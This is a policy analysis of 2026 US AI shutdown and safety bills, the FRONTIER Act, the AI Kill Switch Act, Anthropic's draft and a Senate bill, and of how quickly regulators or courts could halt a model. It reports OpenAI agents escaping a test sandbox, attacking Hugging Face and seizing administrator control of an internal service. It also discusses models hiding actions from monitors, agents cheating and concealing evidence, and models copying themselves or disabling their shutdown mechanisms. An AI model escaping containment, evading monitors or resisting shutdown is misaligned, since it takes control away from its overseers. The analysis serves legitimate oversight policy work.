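The sponsors present the bill as a single national standard. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte, fellow cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had objected to that draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. Purser praised the auditing provisions and the narrower limits on state laws but still wanted changes to the text.

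Much of the dispute had been over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call reported that Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law that makes developers describe their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It also reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

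The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. This is narrower than the June draft, but it has no end date. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but if the sponsors' reading is right, those three laws would lose most of their force on enactment. Federal incident reporting might not begin until 180 days after that, and federal safety frameworks and audits might not begin until a year after.

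State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, but a state's case would have to wait if the US Attorney General brought one over the same violations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* had criticized a similar arrangement in the June draft, because the federal government could pause a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own.

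The bill's three areas do not include shutting a model down, and the clause that makes section 8 the exclusive route applies only to federal officials. California could therefore probably still pass a shutdown duty like SB 1047's, but without the accompanying audits and incident reports. Under such a law, a state attorney general could go to court even if the Secretary declined to act.

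## The AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic's draft and other rival bills of 2026

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model because of a predicted catastrophe and defend the decision afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival proposal from 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after an incident. Another rival from that year, a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model. Three senators have also been negotiating a bill in private.

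| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate negotiators' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request | The government, with its exact powers still under discussion in September |
| What they must find | A "covered incident" has occurred | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The model is unsafe |
| How long a stop lasts | No limit stated | 45 days at first | Not public |
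| Role of the courts | Review the order afterwards | Decide beforehand | Hear a company's challenge |

### How the AI Kill Switch Act works

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

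The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines an AI system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The bill covers a company if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

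A threshold set in dollars corresponds to more computing as the price of computing falls. If a rented chip cost $2 an hour and performed 1.4 × 10^18 useful training operations in that time, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the price halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost only about $70 million and would no longer be covered. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could correct this because the bill requires it to update both definitions every year. CISA could tighten or loosen them, whereas the FRONTIER Act only lets officials raise the compute threshold.

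Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain a way to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, also lists an ability to throttle a model, but the bill only requires CISA to consider mandating that and other partial measures, such as disabling one capability or moving an essential service to an earlier version. CISA would decide how quickly a shutdown must work and whether companies must practise it. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due later, 180 days after enactment.

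The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have to agree. The Secretary would need to determine that one of these had occurred outside testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
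- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Press accounts of this trigger conflict. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, refers to systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says the power applies when a deployed model causes such harm. The bill's text requires that something has already happened, but not that anyone has been hurt.

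Read literally, the last two items on the list are broad. They would cover a coding agent that cheats on a task and hides the evidence, because it has concealed an action and pursued an unintended goal. Developers would have to report every such incident within 15 days, so CISA might receive many trivial reports. The Secretary could not shut down a model over one of them, though, because an order must be proportionate to the incident.

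The exception for testing could cause more trouble, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as something done in a controlled environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could reply that its test was still running.

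The 15-day reporting deadline is also slow. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, its report would have been due on 4 August. By then the company had already shut down the last version of the model it was worried about.

Once the Secretary issued an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then have to verify compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection. This requirement is one of the bill's best features, since CAISI has no inspectors to do such checks.

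The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and would probably need to, because the bill sets no end date for the order and does not say when the Secretary must lift it.

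Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Over 45 days that comes to $900 million, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for one continuing violation. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would matter more than the penalties to a company willing to pay them.

### Can a developer switch off a system on other people's computers?

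TechTarget warns that developers might find a kill switch challenging to implement. How hard it is depends mostly on who holds the weights.

If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, switching it off is fairly easy. An agent on a customer's computer typically sends a request to the developer's server at every step, so it stops when the server stops responding. In June, Anthropic cut off all users of Fable within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. But programs that an agent has already started, such as a scheduled script or malicious code, keep running without it, and the owners of the affected computers have to find and remove them.

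Many companies also sell access to their models through cloud providers. These companies need a contract or a technical control that lets them stop the provider's copies too. The bill could cover a large cloud provider directly if the provider earned enough from the model.

A developer that publishes its weights could program the official software to ask for permission before each session, but anyone with the weights could run them in other software that skips the check. Stolen weights, or a model that has copied itself to an outside computer, could also run without it. Officials would have to find the machines running these copies and go to their owners.

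Unlike SB 1047, the Kill Switch Act does not explicitly limit the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, although it directs CISA, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available. A developer that sold a hosted model and published its weights would need CISA to say whether turning off its own servers was enough.

Shutting down a model inside the company that made it can also be difficult, as OpenAI found in July. A developer needs an up-to-date list of every copy of the model and every job that uses it, or staff may miss some. It also has to prevent the model from controlling the shutdown system. A model that gained administrator control of that system, as OpenAI's agents did with another internal service, could disable it. CISA could write rules on both points, but the bill does not require it to.

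### Anthropic's draft and its court order

In June, Anthropic called for a government power to block dangerous deployments. Congressional offices wanted to see the idea as a bill, and the company gave a few of them a draft. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

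*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with several penalties and time limits in brackets or missing. The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It could therefore apply to some of the Claude models that Kaplan said were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

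Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. They would have to register with Commerce but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws and the FRONTIER Act call catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

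### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to get a licence from Commerce.

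The critics' other main objection is to the court procedure. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Commerce would need its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

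Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a post that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints at length. He said that Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. He also said that Anthropic had taken its harm thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

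Mowshowitz replies that officials can weigh harms against benefits for ordinary workplace dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He adds that the government might be able to see inside the company only through an evaluator the developer chose. Hashim thinks Anthropic is mostly protecting itself from a capricious administration. That may be true, but Judge Lin's ruling in the Pentagon case gives the company's fear some basis.

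Critics and Anthropic also disagree about how the draft would affect existing powers. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, and Hashim concludes that it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Cimino said that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, Commerce could avoid the judge by sending another export letter, so the draft would give Anthropic little protection from an order like the one in June. If the critics are right, federal officials would have no other way to suspend a model once a judge refused.

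The draft would also override state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These probably include the framework for certifying AI evaluators that Governor Newsom signed into law on 9 September, less than three weeks before the draft's last edit. According to Hashim, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This could affect cases like Florida's, which seeks to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

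Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough". Cimino promised new language making clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text.

Hashim credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The test case concerns the last of these. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) also made a useful recommendation to cover any developer above the compute threshold that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it earned little. That would include a company that kept its best model for internal use.

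### The Senate negotiations

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been working on a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

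Semafor called this the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reports that the senators came close to proposing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Republican senators had also blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Democrats proposed other measures in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that one House member drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. The risk of being sued might make companies more careful, but it would not give officials a way to stop a model within days.

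### How fast could a court act?

Federal judges can act within a day when they have to. Under the workplace safety law that Cimino seems to have had in mind, the Labor Secretary can ask a judge for an order to restrain an imminent danger, and the judge can issue it before the employer is notified. Such an order issued without notice lasts at most five days. In most other federal cases, the limit is 14 days, and the judge can extend it once.

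Preparing the case would take longer. These are rough estimates for Anthropic's draft, and they assume that the court could use the usual emergency procedure.

| Step | Urgent order, without hearing the developer | Order after hearing the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce gathers evidence and writes its petition | 3 days | 7 days |
| The developer responds | None | 7 days |
| The judge decides | 1 day | 3 days |
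| Total | 4 days | 17 days |

An urgent order could therefore arrive on the Friday of the test case if everything went well. It could easily take longer, since METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A judge who had to decide every technical question without deferring to Commerce would probably want to hear from the company's experts too.

### Ordering first or going to court first

The case for letting a regulator order a pause before a judge rules is that waiting can cost more than pausing. Suppose a pause costs the developer $20 million a day and the judge needs ten days. Pausing immediately then costs $200 million. Waiting costs more, on average, if the pause would prevent a $1 billion disaster that had more than a 20% chance of happening in those ten days. For a $100 billion disaster, the chance would only have to exceed 0.2%. If the danger is loss of control over AI, an order that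 comes ten days late may be useless.

The FRONTIER Act's unpublished provisional orders are also easier to keep secret than a court case. A court filing could reveal to foreign intelligence services which company has a dangerous model and weak security. Judges can seal documents, but more people learn of the case, and someone may notice that it exists. But the secrecy of the provisional orders would also hide a badly reasoned order from anyone who might object to it.

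The calculation assumes that officials are trying to prevent a disaster. An official who wants to hurt a company can also issue an order without going to court first, and may get what they want just by threatening to. If the official had to go to court, a threat without evidence would be much less frightening. A judge would also catch some honest mistakes, such as officials overestimating the danger of a jailbreak because they had heard only one side.

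On balance, ordering first is better for the first few days, because most wrongful pauses can be undone and some AI disasters could not be. But it needs a much earlier check than Congress has proposed. The Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court at once, but the company has to bring the case, and the FRONTIER Act keeps most challenges out of court until a final order. Instead, an order could take effect at once and lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. Officials could still meet the Friday deadline, but they would have to start preparing their evidence immediately.

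### The test case under the three designs

Under the Kill Switch Act, faster research is not a covered incident, so the developer's warning alone would not justify an order. Officials could subpoena records on Tuesday. If these showed that, outside a test, the model had hidden something from its monitors, the Secretary could consult the other two officials and issue an order by Friday. The order might have to be mild, since it must fit the incident. The Secretary could make the company preserve the weights, but the bill does not expressly allow an order to guard them better.

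The company could also argue that the bill does not apply, because it covers only companies that offer their system to others, and nobody outside the company can use this model. Homeland Security would reply that a company covered because of its public products must be able to shut down all its covered technology, including unreleased models. The bill would not cover a company with no large public product.

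Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model's use as well as its release, so it could probably apply to an internal model. The evaluator would have records of the company's earlier work, although its last assessment could be almost six months old. Commerce would have to prove that mass casualties or enormous damage were imminent, with little evidence beyond productivity figures. A judge would probably refuse the order, or at least ask for more evidence than Commerce could produce by Friday.

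The Senate bill, as Stan describes it, would let officials block a model's release. Unless the senators extend the bill to cover internal use, officials could not use this power against a model the company did not plan to release.

### What the bills leave out

The Kill Switch Act would require CISA to write binding rules within 90 days, revise them yearly, read incident reports, answer appeals within five days and inspect companies after an order, but it provides no money or staff. CISA specializes in protecting computer networks, and the bill does not give it the use of CAISI's testers, though the Secretary must consult the head of Commerce about an order. The bill also puts no supervisor inside companies and does not require them to name a contact for officials, so CISA would have to arrange those contacts itself.

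Anthropic's draft would let Commerce see some of what happens inside companies through the evaluators, and have some contact through their reports. The developers would pay for the evaluations. But Commerce would need its own technical experts to build a case that a judge would accept, and lawyers ready to file it within days. The draft has a line for Commerce's funding, but Rijo found that Anthropic left the amount blank.
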